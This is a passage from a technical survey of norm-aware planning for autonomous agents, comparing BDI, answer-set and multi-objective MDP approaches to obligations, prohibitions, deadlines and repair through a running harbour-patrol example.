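Tůmová's road example already contains a rule of this type, which says that a car that comes back from the sidewalk must stay on the road for at least four steps. Its automaton needs five states to track this duty. But counting deleted steps can make the penalty for breaking such a rule too small. Suppose the car spends one step on the sidewalk, three on the road and five more on the sidewalk. Deleting the first sidewalk step is enough to satisfy the rule, because the three road steps then no longer follow a sidewalk step. Similarly, if a report is due within five steps of a boat's detection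 and the detection lasts one step, the penalty for a report a hundred steps late is no larger than for one a single step late.

Deadlines cause a further problem for cars that replan several times a second. If the planner scores each new plan only on future behavior, the five-second limit for returning restarts with every plan, and the car can delay its return indefinitely. The planner therefore has to carry over the time of the crossing, or the current state of the rule's automaton, from one plan to the next.

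## Belief-desire-intention agents that check plans against norms

The planners described so far build a course of action out of single actions. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent instead picks ready-made plans from a library its programmer wrote. This lets it respond quickly when circumstances change, but most BDI agents do not look far ahead. They are good at starting a repair after someone has broken a norm, but much worse at predicting the violation.

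### Events, plans and norms

A BDI agent's beliefs are its record of the state of the world, its desires are the goals it might pursue, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. Each plan in its library has a triggering event, a context in which it can be used, and a body of actions and subgoals. For example, a patrol boat's plan might be triggered by the event "unauthorised boat detected", require enough fuel, and consist of leaving port, approaching the other boat and hailing it. When an event occurs, the agent finds the plans for that event, discards those whose context does not hold, and commits to one of the rest. It then carries out the plan step by step while watching for new events.

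*Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents* (Dignum, Morley and colleagues, 2000) adds norms to this loop. When the condition of an obligation becomes true, the agent receives a "deontic event" and looks for a plan to handle it, as it would for any other event. The obvious plan is to fulfil the obligation, but the agent's plan library may also contain a plan for evading it, such as leaving the country.

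Dignum and colleagues approach conflicts by ordering the possible states in several ways. One ordering ranks states by their benefit to a society, and covers standards that nobody enforces directly, such as starting work at nine so that colleagues can plan meetings. Other orderings rank states by the punishment an agent would face for failing a particular person or organisation. Because the orderings are separate, an agent can owe one thing to Bill and the opposite to Chris without contradiction. The logic extends Prohairetic Deontic Logic, which Gasparini and colleagues also use. Dignum and colleagues say that they do not have a complete solution for resolving conflicts.

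In 2009 Meneguzzi and Luck took a more direct approach, in which norms change the agent's plan library. According to Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, the agent adds a plan to fulfil an obligation when it comes into force, and suppresses the plans that would breach a prohibition while that prohibition is in force. The agent can ignore a norm, but Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, point out that it cannot weigh up a norm and deliberately violate it. The norms are also coarse, since a prohibition can rule out one specific instance of a plan or all of its instances, but not, for example, only flights below a certain height.

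### Simulating a plan before choosing it

Meneguzzi and colleagues' own model, ν-BDI, ranks the usable plans by how well they comply with the norms and leaves the plan library unchanged. Each norm has an activation condition and an expiration condition, which the agent checks whenever its beliefs change. If the activation condition holds for a particular case and the expiration condition does not, the agent adds a copy of the norm for that case. It deletes the copy when the expiration condition becomes true.

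In the paper's example, area 1 of a town is flooding. The agent has a plan to isolate the area, evacuate the people to another area, and send in emergency services from a third. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area, and another requires the emergency services to come from areas 2 to 4. Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, so the first step of the plan activates a norm that prohibits evacuating people there in the second. To catch such effects, the agent simulates each version of the plan, updating its beliefs and norms after every action. It then subtracts the number of violations from the number of norms fulfilled.

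| Evacuate to | Send services from | Prohibition | Obligation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 or 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| Area 3 or 4 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

The full formula also adds a value for achieving the agent's goals, so a valuable enough goal can justify a violation. It multiplies all violations by one weight and all fulfilments by another, so moving people into a danger zone counts the same as calling the emergency services from too far away. A designer could give each norm its own weight, but would then face the usual difficulties of weighted sums.

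Rewarding fulfilment causes its own problem, because a repaired violation can score as well as compliance. Suppose one agent controls both the drone and the helicopter, and O1 forbids the drone to leave the restricted area before dusk. The agent cannot count a prohibition as fulfilled until it expires, so a compliant plan that ends in the afternoon scores 0. If the drone leaves and the helicopter takes over, the plan loses a point for violating O1 and gains one for fulfilling O2, so it also scores 0. Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest giving contrary-to-duty obligations such as O2 only a small positive value, to represent partial reparation. With a value of 0.2, the repaired violation would score −0.8 and rank correctly between compliance and an unrepaired violation.

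The agent stops checking its copy of a prohibition after the first violation, so repeated violations count only once, as with PDDL3's `always` preferences.

### Scheduling by deadline and sanction

An agent may have time for any one of its duties but not for all of them. Alechina, Dastani and Logan address this problem in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (2012) with the programming language N-2APL. In their setting, an organisation monitors the agents and sends them obligations and prohibitions. An obligation specifies a state to bring about, a deadline, and a sanction for missing it. For instance, a reviewer who does not return a conference paper on time goes on a blacklist.

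An N-2APL agent ranks its goals by how much it wants to achieve them, and its norms by how much it wants to avoid the sanctions. A higher-priority goal or norm always takes precedence over any number of lower-priority ones. The priorities therefore form strict levels, like those in the harbour's severity order, and N-2APL does not need weights to keep them separate.

The scheduling algorithm goes through the agent's plans from the highest priority to the lowest.

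1. If the plan would breach a prohibition of higher priority than the plan itself, the agent drops it.
2. If the plan can run alongside others, the agent starts it at once, provided that it can finish by its deadline.
3. If the plan cannot overlap with others of its kind, the agent inserts it into a queue ordered by deadline. It keeps the plan only if everything in the queue can still finish on time.

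Suppose the helicopter has three jobs, none of which can overlap:

| Job | Priority | Time needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept an intruder | Highest | 20 min | 40 min |
| Check the restricted area | Middle | 15 min | 20 min |
| Deliver a spare part | Lowest | 10 min | 42 min |

The algorithm uses priority to choose which jobs to keep and deadlines to order them. It schedules the interception first, then places the check before it because the check has an earlier deadline. The check finishes after 15 minutes and the interception after 35. The delivery would finish after 45 minutes, which is too late, so the agent drops it.

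Alechina and colleagues call the result "preference-maximal". This means that the chosen plans can all meet their deadlines, and that each plan left out either could not meet its deadline even on its own, clashes with chosen plans of equal or higher priority, or breaches a prohibition of equal or higher priority. Alechina and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finds such a set, in time that grows with the square of the number of plans.

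A preference-maximal set is not always the best one. Suppose three jobs have equal priority, and the first conflicts with both of the others, which are compatible with each other. If the algorithm processes the first job before the others, the agent does one job when it could have done two. Finding the best set is NP-complete, because with numerical priorities it includes the knapsack problem.

The guarantee also depends on restrictive assumptions. The agent must know in advance how long each plan takes, and prohibitions cannot have deadlines in clock time, which excludes norms such as "the drone must not reveal its location before midnight". Alechina and colleagues prove that allowing such deadlines would make the scheduling problem intractable.

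Sanctions are also a questionable measure of a violation's severity, because the ranking reflects how much the agent minds each sanction, which may differ from how grave the rule-makers consider the violation. An agent that does not care about being blacklisted will give reviewing a low priority, and one that puts all its own goals first may violate every norm. The ranking is also complete, so the agent cannot leave O1 and O5 uncompared.

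Missed deadlines are another difficulty. An N-2APL agent abandons an obligation once it can no longer meet the deadline, because the sanction is then certain, and a ν-BDI agent deletes an obligation when it expires. If O4 requires a report within ten minutes, neither agent has a reason to send one after eleven minutes unless the designer adds a contrary-to-duty norm that requires a late report.

### A violation as the trigger for its repair

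Activation offers a simple way to handle contrary-to-duty obligations. The agent records the violation, or the state it produces, as a belief, which activates the norm that requires the repair. In *Normative KGP Agents*, Sadri, Stathis and Toni give the example of John, who has £600 and is about to spend £500 on a computer when he is fined £150 for parking illegally. The fine creates a duty to pay, but he can't afford both, so a priority rule determines whether he pays. If John ranks social duties above personal goals, he pays the fine and perhaps settles for a cheaper upgrade. If he ranks them the other way round, he buys the computer.

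O1 and O2 fit this pattern. The belief that the drone is not monitoring activates O2, the helicopter carries out its surveillance plan, and O2 expires when the drone returns. The agent records when the duty began and why, which a PDDL3 preference or an LPP list does not provide. ν-BDI also stores each violation as a belief. Meneguzzi and colleagues note that this could help in modelling contrary-to-duty norms, but they leave the details to future work. However, ν-BDI treats an obligation as fulfilled as soon as its condition has been met, so a helicopter that flew over the area for a moment would satisfy O2. To keep it there, the designer would have to forbid leaving the area unwatched.

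The larger problem is that the agent can miss a chance to prevent a violation. Suppose O1 applies only by day, and tonight the drone can either recharge or photograph the harbour wall. If it takes the photographs, its battery will run out at noon tomorrow and the helicopter will have to take over. Neither plan violates a norm tonight, and both end before dawn, so even ν-BDI, which simulates each plan to its end, finds no difference in compliance. If the photographs have any value, the drone takes them. At noon it leaves its post, O2 comes into force, and the helicopter takes off if it is free. The agent has reacted correctly at every step, yet it could have avoided the violation by recharging. A planner that compares whole trajectories would have recharged the drone, provided that its trajectories extended to the next day.

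An N-2APL agent is in an even weaker position. The organisation holds the conditional norms and sends an obligation only once its condition is true, so the agent may not know that O2 exists until the drone has left.

Dignum and colleagues noticed this difficulty in 2000. In their example, Al has promised to do a small task for Bob, and should tell Bob if he decides not to do it. The duty to tell Bob does not exist until Al has made that decision. But if failing to tell Bob would badly damage Al's reputation, Al should take this into account while deciding. Sadri and colleagues partly address this by letting planned actions activate norms. John's plan to extend his house is enough to create a duty to inform the local authority, and he can drop the plan if he dislikes the consequences.

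Winikoff and colleagues rely on the designer to anticipate how plans and norms interact. They turn each norm into a goal with two plans, one for complying with the norm and one for violating it, and label each plan with its consequences. In their example, a commuter who takes the train must buy a ticket or risk a fine. The designer links the train plan to the ticket norm, so the agent can consider the cost of the ticket or the fine when choosing between the train and other ways of getting to work. This works with existing BDI software, which does not look ahead. In the harbour, the designer could label the photography plan "may leave the area unwatched tomorrow". But somebody has to foresee each such connection, and the label's accuracy may depend on the state of the battery that night.

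### Two planners from 2026

Two recent systems also start with a ready-made plan and check it against norms. Like HTNPLAN-P, both use hierarchical task networks, whose methods play much the same role as a BDI agent's plans.

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, make permission a precondition of a plan. Their agent, SocialBot, learns people's privacy rules from what they tell it and answers a question about someone only if it can prove that this person would permit the answer. People often revise these rules, so the agent must resolve conflicts between them. When sharing is forbidden by default, a permission overrides a prohibition only if it came later and covers the same behaviour or part of it. In all other conflicts, the prohibition applies.

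In one test dialogue, Plato says that he likes juice and soda. He tells SocialBot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then adds that it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot declines to say. The permission came later, but the prohibition takes precedence where the two overlap because neither rule contains the other. The permission covers only juice but applies to any listener, while the prohibition covers all drinks but applies only to Socrates.

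Olson and colleagues tested SocialBot on 1,536 artificial dialogues covering the possible combinations of conflicts, statements and questions, and it gave the right answer every time. This is good evidence that the program implements its rules correctly, but weaker evidence of how it would perform in real conversations, since the only action tested was sharing a preference and each decision involved only one person's rules.

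The design cannot represent repair, because obligations never prompt the agent to act. The obligation "You must share my health conditions with my children" only permits SocialBot to share them if the occasion arises. Similarly, O2 would permit the helicopter to take over from the drone but give it no reason to.

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, study agents that depart from their instructions on moral grounds. Before each step, their "deontic" agent compares the state its next action would produce with those that other available actions would produce. If another state is normatively better, the agent switches to the action that produces it and leaves the rest of its task list unchanged.

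They compared five agents in 1,000 simulated rescue missions on a 20-by-20 grid. Each agent had to reach an assigned victim within 45 time units and bring them to safety. A norm forbade entering hazard zones. The "amoral" agent ignored this norm. Two others, one of them called "dutiful", obeyed it and could make detours to rescue other victims. Another made such detours without treating the norm as binding. In one version of the test, entering a hazard cell took six time units instead of one.

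| Agent | Assigned victim rescued, hazards slow | Assigned victim rescued, hazards not slow |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 72.6% | 100% |
| Deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% |

The deontic agent never entered a hazard zone in either version. Its advantage in the first version is weak evidence for the value of obeying norms, because the amoral agent took short routes through hazards even when they slowed it down. An agent that looked for the fastest route would have avoided many of the same cells. The second version measures the effect of compliance alone, a loss of about 19 percentage points.

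Because the swapping rule compares states, a designer could rank "drone watching" above "only the helicopter watching" and both above "nobody watching", which would put repairs in the right place. But because the rule looks one step ahead, it can make the drone's battery problem worse. Suppose the battery is running low during the day and the plan is to recharge now, while the helicopter is free to cover. Recharging leads to a state that violates O1 and staying on watch does not, so the rule replaces recharging with staying on watch. The drone then stays at its post until the battery is empty, and by then the helicopter may be gone.

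The dutiful agent looks further ahead, but only for its assigned task. Before making a detour, it checks whether it could still reach the assigned victim in time. A third agent that avoided hazards and made detours, but lacked this check, rescued the assigned victim in only 50.7% of missions when hazards did not slow it down. It also rescued fewer victims overall, 1.36 per mission compared with 1.54. A similar check could test whether the drone will have enough charge for tomorrow's watch, but Muñoz-Avila and colleagues note that each new domain needs its own repair rules, so a designer would have to write the check specially.

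## Planners that weigh violations against goals

A ν-BDI agent can break a norm to achieve a valuable goal, but it chooses only among the plans in its library. Other planners generate whole plans and compare what each plan achieves with the norms it breaks. Most of them assign every violation a penalty in points, which a sufficiently valuable goal can outweigh.

### Goals achieved minus norms violated

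Many of these planners use answer set programming (ASP), in which the programmer describes what a solution looks like instead of writing a procedure to find one. The description is a list of rules. A solver searches for answer sets, which are collections of facts that satisfy every rule and contain nothing the rules do not support. For planning, one rule lets the agent take or omit any action at each step, and others define the actions' effects. Constraints eliminate impossible sequences, such as flying without fuel. Each remaining answer set describes a plan, and an optimisation statement ranks the plans by preference.

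*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) uses ASP to plan for a single agent with several goals, each of which has a value. A norm obliges or forbids the agent to start a certain action within a set time after another action ends, and violating it carries a penalty. A plan has to achieve at least one goal. Its utility is the total value of the goals it achieves minus the total penalty for its violations.

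In their example, the agent plans for a rescue team after an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. The team must not start building a shelter within three time units of detecting a shock, and must stop the water supply within two units of detecting poison. The penalty is 5 for violating the first norm and 10 for violating the second. The solver finds three plans.

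| Plan | Goals achieved | Violations | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital | None | 25 |
| 2 | Hospital, camp | Shelter ban, twice | 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33 |
| 3 | Hospital, camp | None | 43 |

The agent chooses plan 3 because its better timing makes the violations unnecessary. Without plan 3, the agent would choose plan 2 and break the ban twice for the sake of the camp, whereas a planner that put norms first would settle for the hospital alone.

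Shams, De Vos and colleagues presented an earlier version of the model in *Implementation of Normative Practical Reasoning with Durative Actions*. That version rejected any plan that both achieved a goal and obeyed an obligation whose action would undo something the goal needs. The 2017 model counts a goal as achieved if its conditions all hold at a single moment, so the team can run the hospital first and stop the water afterwards.

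Each occurrence of a norm's trigger creates a new copy of the norm with its own penalty, so the penalties for violating different copies add up. Violating the same copy again does not increase the penalty, and neither does a longer delay once the deadline has passed. A late report therefore incurs the same penalty as no report.

The triggers are the weakest part of the model, because only the agent's own actions can activate a norm. O2 could apply after the action "drone leaves its post", but O4 applies when nobody intercepts a boat, which is not an action. An agent can also avoid a norm by not taking the action that activates it. If it never tests the water, it never detects poison and never acquires the duty to stop the supply. A harbour team could avoid O3 in the same way by not looking for boats. Shams and colleagues suggest letting states activate norms as well. This would solve the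 problem with O4, and it would remove the incentive not to look if the norm referred to the poison rather than to its detection.

### Reasons instead of numbers

The rescue team can learn little from a score of 33 about why a plan breaks a rule. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms*, replace the numbers with a partial order of preference over goals and norms. Every goal that a plan misses and every norm that it violates counts as an objection to the plan. The plan is "justified" if, for each objection, it achieves a goal or obeys a norm that conflicts with the neglected one and does not rank below it. An operator who asked why the drone had left its post could be told that O3 required it to intercept a boat and that O3 is more serious than O1.

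The method then compares the justified plans by their goals. Plan A beats plan B if, for every goal that only B achieves, A achieves a more important goal that B misses. A similar test on violations breaks ties, and a designer can choose to apply that test first.

The 2019 example adds a third norm, which forbids stopping the water within three time units of building a shelter. It also requires the hospital to run throughout a fixed period.

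| Plan | Goals achieved | Norms violated | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital, camp | Third | Yes |
| 2 | Hospital, camp | Second, third | Yes |
| 3 | Camp | None | Yes |
| 4 | Camp | Second, third | No |

If the agent has no preferences, plan 1 is best, since it achieves more goals than plan 3 and violates fewer norms than plan 2. If the agent ranks the third norm above the hospital, Shams and colleagues find that only plan 3 remains justified. The second result is odd, because a ban on stopping the water can hardly hinder a hospital that needs water. By their own definition, a ban conflicts with a goal only if the banned action would help achieve that goal.

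The partial order can rank O3 above O1 and O5 without ranking O1 against O5. However, if it leaves even one pair of plans unranked, the method compares violations by counting them instead, for every pair. This happens, for example, when one plan violates only O1 and another violates only O5. Among justified plans with the same goals, a plan that lets an intruder through (one violation) would then beat a plan in which the drone leaves its post and reveals its location (two).

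### Sanctions that change what an agent can do

Fagundes and colleagues (2010) model the effects of a sanction instead of assigning it a penalty in points, which would require someone to have worked out how much the sanction matters. Their agent acts in an MDP, and a sanction changes its abilities or the probabilities of its actions' outcomes. The penalty for a violation is then the reward the agent can expect to lose as a result.

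Suppose the harbour authority grounds a drone for ten hours after it reveals its location, and the drone earns one point for each hour in the air. At the start of a twelve-hour shift, being grounded loses it 10 points. In the last hour it loses at most 1, if the drone plans only to the end of the shift. Nobody has to assign a point value to the violation, but the points lost depend on when the violation happens and have little to do with how serious it is. The same mechanism can encourage repair, for example if the authority lets the drone fly again once the team has filed a report.

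Shams and colleagues describe a related approach, "pressured" compliance, in which an agent whose goals do not conflict with a norm obeys it only if the punishment would hinder one of those goals. They add a cost to every violation so that the agent also has a reason to comply when the punishment would not affect its goals.

### Penalties and behaviour modes

In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) combine point penalties with a richer rule language, AOPL-P. A rule permits, forbids or requires an action under stated conditions. Strict rules have no exceptions. A conflicting strict rule overrides any rule marked "normally", as does a conflicting "normally" rule that the designer ranks higher. An agent can violate either kind of rule. A separate statement sets each rule's penalty, which may depend on the circumstances. In the paper's driving example, the penalty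 for exceeding a low speed limit is 1 point if the excess is under 10 mph, 2 points if it is 10 to 19 mph, and 3 points if it is greater.

A translator turns the rules into ASP, and the planner records each penalty with its rule and time step, so an operator can see which rules a plan breaks and when. Conditions can refer to states, which makes it easy to write O2, the rule that the helicopter must monitor the area if the drone is not monitoring it. Penalties accumulate at every step, so a long lapse adds up to a larger penalty than a short one. The language does not cover deadlines.

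A human controller chooses the agent's behaviour mode, which determines how much the rules matter. In an earlier planner by Harders and Inclezan, an agent in Safe or Normal mode never breaks a rule, while one in Risky mode ignores the rules and looks for the shortest plan. Glaze and Inclezan (2025), in *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, let the controller change the mode during a task. Their example is a mining robot that has to collect gold, silver and iron, in that order. In Safe mode, which also confines it to low-risk locations, the robot needs 14 actions. It needs 12 in Normal mode and 7 in Risky mode. If the controller switches it from Safe to Normal after three actions and to Risky after seven, it needs 10. The robot makes a new plan after each switch and judges its earlier actions by the mode it was in at the time.

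The Risky mode treats all violations alike. Tummala and Inclezan replace it with an emergency mode, which minimises time first and uses penalties to break ties. Their non-emergency mode minimises penalties first and uses time to break ties. In one scenario, the car's shortest route leads past a no-entry sign. In emergency mode the car ignores the sign and speeds on all four roads, arriving after 30 time units with 15 penalty points. In non-emergency mode it takes a longer route, waits for a stopped school bus and arrives after 67 units with no penalties.

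Both orders are lexicographic, so neither mode trades violations off against other objectives. The paper also describes an option closer to a trade-off, in which the controller sets a latest arrival time and the planner minimises penalties within that limit.

The three-point scale also does not always favor the lower of two illegal speeds. The emergency plan drives at 85 mph on roads with limits of 45 and 25 mph. Driving at 65 mph would incur the same 3 points and take just as long, because the model assigns the same travel time to every speed above 55 mph.

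Tummala and Inclezan do not let saving time outweigh harm to people. They raise the penalty for breaking the rules on pedestrians and school buses to 50 and then exclude any plan that incurs it, so the size of the penalty does not affect the choice. For dilemmas in which every plan harms somebody, the designer can instead set the planner to minimise these penalties first.

Tummala and Inclezan compared their planner with Harders and Inclezan's in 13 driving scenarios. In six of them, the older planner's Risky mode found a shorter plan than the new emergency mode because it did not stop for people. The new planner was slower in the driving scenarios, taking 3.6 to 5.5 seconds when the car had six speeds to choose from and 12.6 to 18.6 seconds when it had eleven, while the older one always took less than 2 seconds. Skipping rules about actions that are physically impossible at the time cut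 the new planner's times to 2.6 to 3.4 seconds and 4.5 to 6.0 seconds. In 14 simpler scenarios, where a robot moves between rooms, the new planner took under half a second and the older one 2 to 4 seconds. The penalties in these tests are illustrative, and Tummala and Inclezan expect experts in ethics and traffic regulation to set the real ones.

### When the agent is unsure of the facts

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) describes an agent that may not know which norms apply. ("Doxastic" means "concerning belief".) The agent chooses the decision with the smallest total weight of violated norms. If its beliefs don't settle whether a relevant fact is true, it assumes the worst case.

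In their example, a car believes that an emergency vehicle is approaching from behind but does not know whether there is a cyclist on its right. Failing to move right for the emergency vehicle is a violation of weight 1, and moving right when a cyclist is there is a violation of weight 2. The car stays put because moving right could lead to the heavier violation, while staying put has weight 1 whether or not there is a cyclist. If there is no cyclist, this is the wrong decision, because moving right would not have been a violation.

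Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that such mismatches disappear if the norms depend on the agent's beliefs and those beliefs are true. For instance, the ban on moving right could apply whenever the car cannot rule out a cyclist, and the duty to move right only when the car can rule one out. The car still stays put, but it no longer violates any norm. Under these conditions, the problem translates efficiently into MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem for which fast solvers exist. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation.

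Assuming the worst ignores probability, so it can make a planner too cautious. Suppose violating O3 carries a penalty of 6, and the drone can leave its post and reveal its location for a total penalty of 2 while the helicopter takes over the watch. The drone will then inspect every floating log that it cannot completely rule out as an intruder.

Engesser and Ciabattoni also argue that any positive weights handle contrary-to-duty obligations correctly because, as with PDDL3 preferences, violating both norms always carries more total weight than violating only the primary one. They add that the designer must choose the weights carefully when several norms interact.

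The same is true once goals have values, which their framework does not include. Suppose the drone has left its post, for a penalty of 1, and violating O2 carries a penalty of 3. The helicopter can either take over the watch or deliver a spare part worth 4. Taking over scores −1, while delivering the part scores 4 − 1 − 3 = 0, so the planner delivers the part and leaves the violation unrepaired. That may be reasonable if the part is urgent, but positive weights alone no longer ensure that the team repairs a violation when it can.

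### Do norms and goals share a unit?

The main argument for weighing violations against goals is that neither norms nor goals should always come first. Suppose an intruder enters the harbour while the patrol boat is away and the helicopter is about to leave on an errand. With the weights 1, 3 and 6 from the PDDL3 encoding, the team's main options are as follows.

| What the team does | Norms violated | Cost | Errand done? |
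|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter intercepts, drone watches | None | 0 | No |
| Helicopter runs the errand, drone intercepts | O1, O2, O5 | 5 | Yes |
| Helicopter runs the errand, drone watches, a report goes out | O3 | 6 | Yes |

If the errand is worth more than 5, the helicopter runs it and the drone goes after the intruder. If the errand is to deliver a spare part, worth 2, the helicopter intercepts the intruder instead. If it is to fly a doctor to an injured sailor, worth 20, the helicopter runs the errand. Both choices seem right. A planner that always put norms first would leave the sailor waiting, and one that always put goals first would leave the area unwatched to deliver a spare part.

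Gasparini and colleagues point out that authorities fix sanctions after the event, in light of the circumstances. This is a serious problem for any planner that needs the sanction specified in advance, as Fagundes and colleagues' does. It is less of a problem for a utility like that of Shams and colleagues, because a designer can set the costs according to how grave each violation is instead of predicting the punishment.

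The objection that goals and norms may have no common unit is harder to answer. A designer may be confident that the hospital matters somewhat more than the camp, and that the water norm matters twice as much as the shelter ban, but not know how many breaches of the ban a camp is worth. The choice of plan can depend on that number. In the earthquake example, halving the value of both goals leaves their relative importance unchanged but reverses the order of the plans, with plan 1 now scoring 12.5 and plan 2 scoring 11.5.

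In the harbour, the weights only separate the severity levels, and they rise to 1, 41 and 861 if every lapse in a 20-step plan counts. Sending the drone to intercept then incurs a penalty of at least 43, even if the area is unwatched for only one step. This exceeds the 20 points for the doctor's flight, so the helicopter stays and the sailor waits, although nobody's view of the sailor or the severity of the norms has changed.

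Defenders of numerical values can reply that a rough value is often enough. With the original weights, the planner sends the doctor if the flight's value is anything above 5, so the designer only has to judge that helping the sailor matters more than leaving an area unwatched and a drone exposed. But a designer who can make that judgement may not need numbers. The designer could instead place the doctor's flight in the severity order as a duty between O2 and O3, and the spare part below O1 and O5. Comparing the options level by level then gives the right choice for both errands.

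As with other strict rankings, though, a planner using this one would send the helicopter even if the flight had only a 1% chance of helping the sailor. If the planner used numerical weights instead, the flight's expected value would fall to 0.2, and the helicopter would stay to intercept the intruder.

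## Multi-objective and multi-agent planning under uncertainty

When actions have chance outcomes, the same policy may violate no norms in one run and a serious one in the next, so a planner can only compare expected violations. A multi-objective MDP tracks the expected value of each objective separately. Each step yields a list of rewards or costs, for example one entry for intruders that get through and another for exposures of the drone. The planner then needs a way to choose between policies that do well on different entries.

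### Three ways to choose a policy

Suppose the harbour team has four possible policies, with these invented costs for an average week:

| Policy | Intruders missed | Drone exposures |
|---|---|---|
| A: The drone intercepts whenever a boat might escape | 0.10 | 5 |
| B: The drone intercepts only if no other vehicle is near | 0.11 | 2 |
| C: The drone never intercepts | 0.30 | 0 |
| D: The drone intercepts every other boat | 0.20 | 4 |

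A weighted sum turns each row into one number. If an exposure has weight 1 and a missed intruder has weight *w*, policy C is best when *w* is below about 10.5, B is best from there up to 300, and A is best above 300. In the PDDL3 encoding, a weight of 6 was enough to rank O3 above the minor norms. Here it selects C, which lets through three intruders every ten weeks. A large enough weight would select A, which misses the fewest intruders, but the required weight grows as the differences in risk shrink. If A missed only 0.0001 fewer intruders than B, instead of 0.01, the weight would have to exceed 30,000.

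A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. B does better than D on both objectives, which eliminates D and leaves three policies. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues find the set of Pareto-optimal policies by solving a series of constrained problems with one objective each. Someone then has to choose a policy from the set. This approach suits norms that the designer doesn't want to rank against each other, such as O1 and O5, but it makes no use of a severity order, so C stays in the set however serious it is to miss an intruder.

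A strict lexicographic order selects A, which stops one more intruder than B every 100 weeks but exposes the drone three more times a week. In *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray and Zilberstein (2015) point out that expected values rarely tie exactly, so the lower-priority objectives usually have no influence. They therefore add slack, an amount by which a policy may fall short of the best value on one objective in order to do better on the next. With a slack of 0.02 for missed intruders, A and B are both acceptable, and the planner selects B because it exposes the drone less.

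Wray and Zilberstein's algorithm applies the slack one decision at a time. It works on partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), where a single agent sees only part of the state and keeps a belief *b*, which assigns a probability to each state. Let *Q*ᵢ(*b*, *a*) be the expected total reward on objective *i* if the agent takes action *a* and then does as well as it can on that objective. The algorithm optimises objective *i* and then keeps action *a* available for the next objective only if

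max *Q*ᵢ(*b*, *a*′) − *Q*ᵢ(*b*, *a*) ≤ *η*ᵢ, where *η*ᵢ = (1 − *γ*)*δ*ᵢ.

The maximum is over all actions *a*′ still available, and *δ*ᵢ is the total slack. The discount factor *γ*, a number below 1, reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. Even if the agent gives up the full *η*ᵢ at every step, its losses add up to *η*ᵢ + *γη*ᵢ + *γ*²*η*ᵢ + … = *η*ᵢ/(1 − *γ*) = *δ*ᵢ.

This guarantee makes the rule too strict. With *γ* = 0.9 and a total slack of 0.02, each decision may lose at most 0.002. If the whole difference of 0.01 between A and B comes from one decision, the rule excludes B, although B is well within the total slack. In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022) note that the resulting policies can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy the slack allows. They instead apply slack to the whole policy.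 Their planner finds the lowest possible cost for the first objective, adds the slack, and uses the sum as a limit while minimising the next cost.

The planner may have to choose at random to use all of the slack. In the harbour example, the best policy under a limit of 0.12 missed intruders chooses B with probability 18/19 and C otherwise. Compared with B alone, this reduces exposures from 2 to about 1.9 and raises missed intruders from 0.11 to 0.12. Within the slack, the minor norm takes strict priority over the grave one, so the planner would accept the same extra risk for an even smaller reduction in exposures.

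Slack also makes the choice depend on policies the team does not adopt. Suppose a fifth policy missed only 0.08 intruders but exposed the drone six times. The limit would fall to 0.10, and a planner that makes no random choices would switch from B to A.

### What strict priority assumes about risk

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 theorem by Hausner that traces the difference between a single reward and a lexicographic list to one axiom of decision theory, continuity. Under continuity, if outcome *p* is better than *q* and *q* is better than *r*, then some gamble between *p* and *r* is exactly as good as *q*. In the harbour, this means some small risk of missing an intruder is exactly as bad as exposing the drone for certain.

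A designer who accepts continuity also accepts a trade-off rate between the two violations, which a weighted sum can represent, so a designer who wants strict priority must reject continuity. Both versions of the theory assume a complete ranking, so O1 and O5 are comparable in both.

A multi-objective MDP can express severity and repair with few additions. The designer can give each severity level its own entry, compare the entries lexicographically, and count violations of O1 and O2 separately, so that an unrepaired violation is penalised more than a repaired one. O4 needs more care because Shakerinava and colleagues assume that past events do not affect preferences about the future, whereas a report is worth sending only after a missed boat. The state must therefore record the missed boat, so that failing to report it counts as a separate violation.

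*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) also lets the priority order depend on the state. In its example, a car can drive itself only on main roads. While the driver is alert, saving time comes first, with ten seconds of slack, and once the driver is tired, reducing fatigue comes first. A harbour designer could similarly make the helicopter's watch more important while the drone is away. Wray and colleagues prove that some policies of this kind cannot be produced by any weighted sum of the objectives. On maps of ten cities, their planner took 1.1 to 4.4 times as long as one that used a weighted sum.

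### Why planning for a team is so hard

In a Dec-POMDP, each agent acts on its own observations and all agents share one reward. A belief about the state is no longer enough to choose an action, because the right action also depends on what the other agents have seen and how they will respond. If the patrol boat has spotted the intruder, the helicopter should stay where it is, but the helicopter may not know about the sighting. Each agent's policy therefore has to specify an action for every sequence of observations the agent might make.

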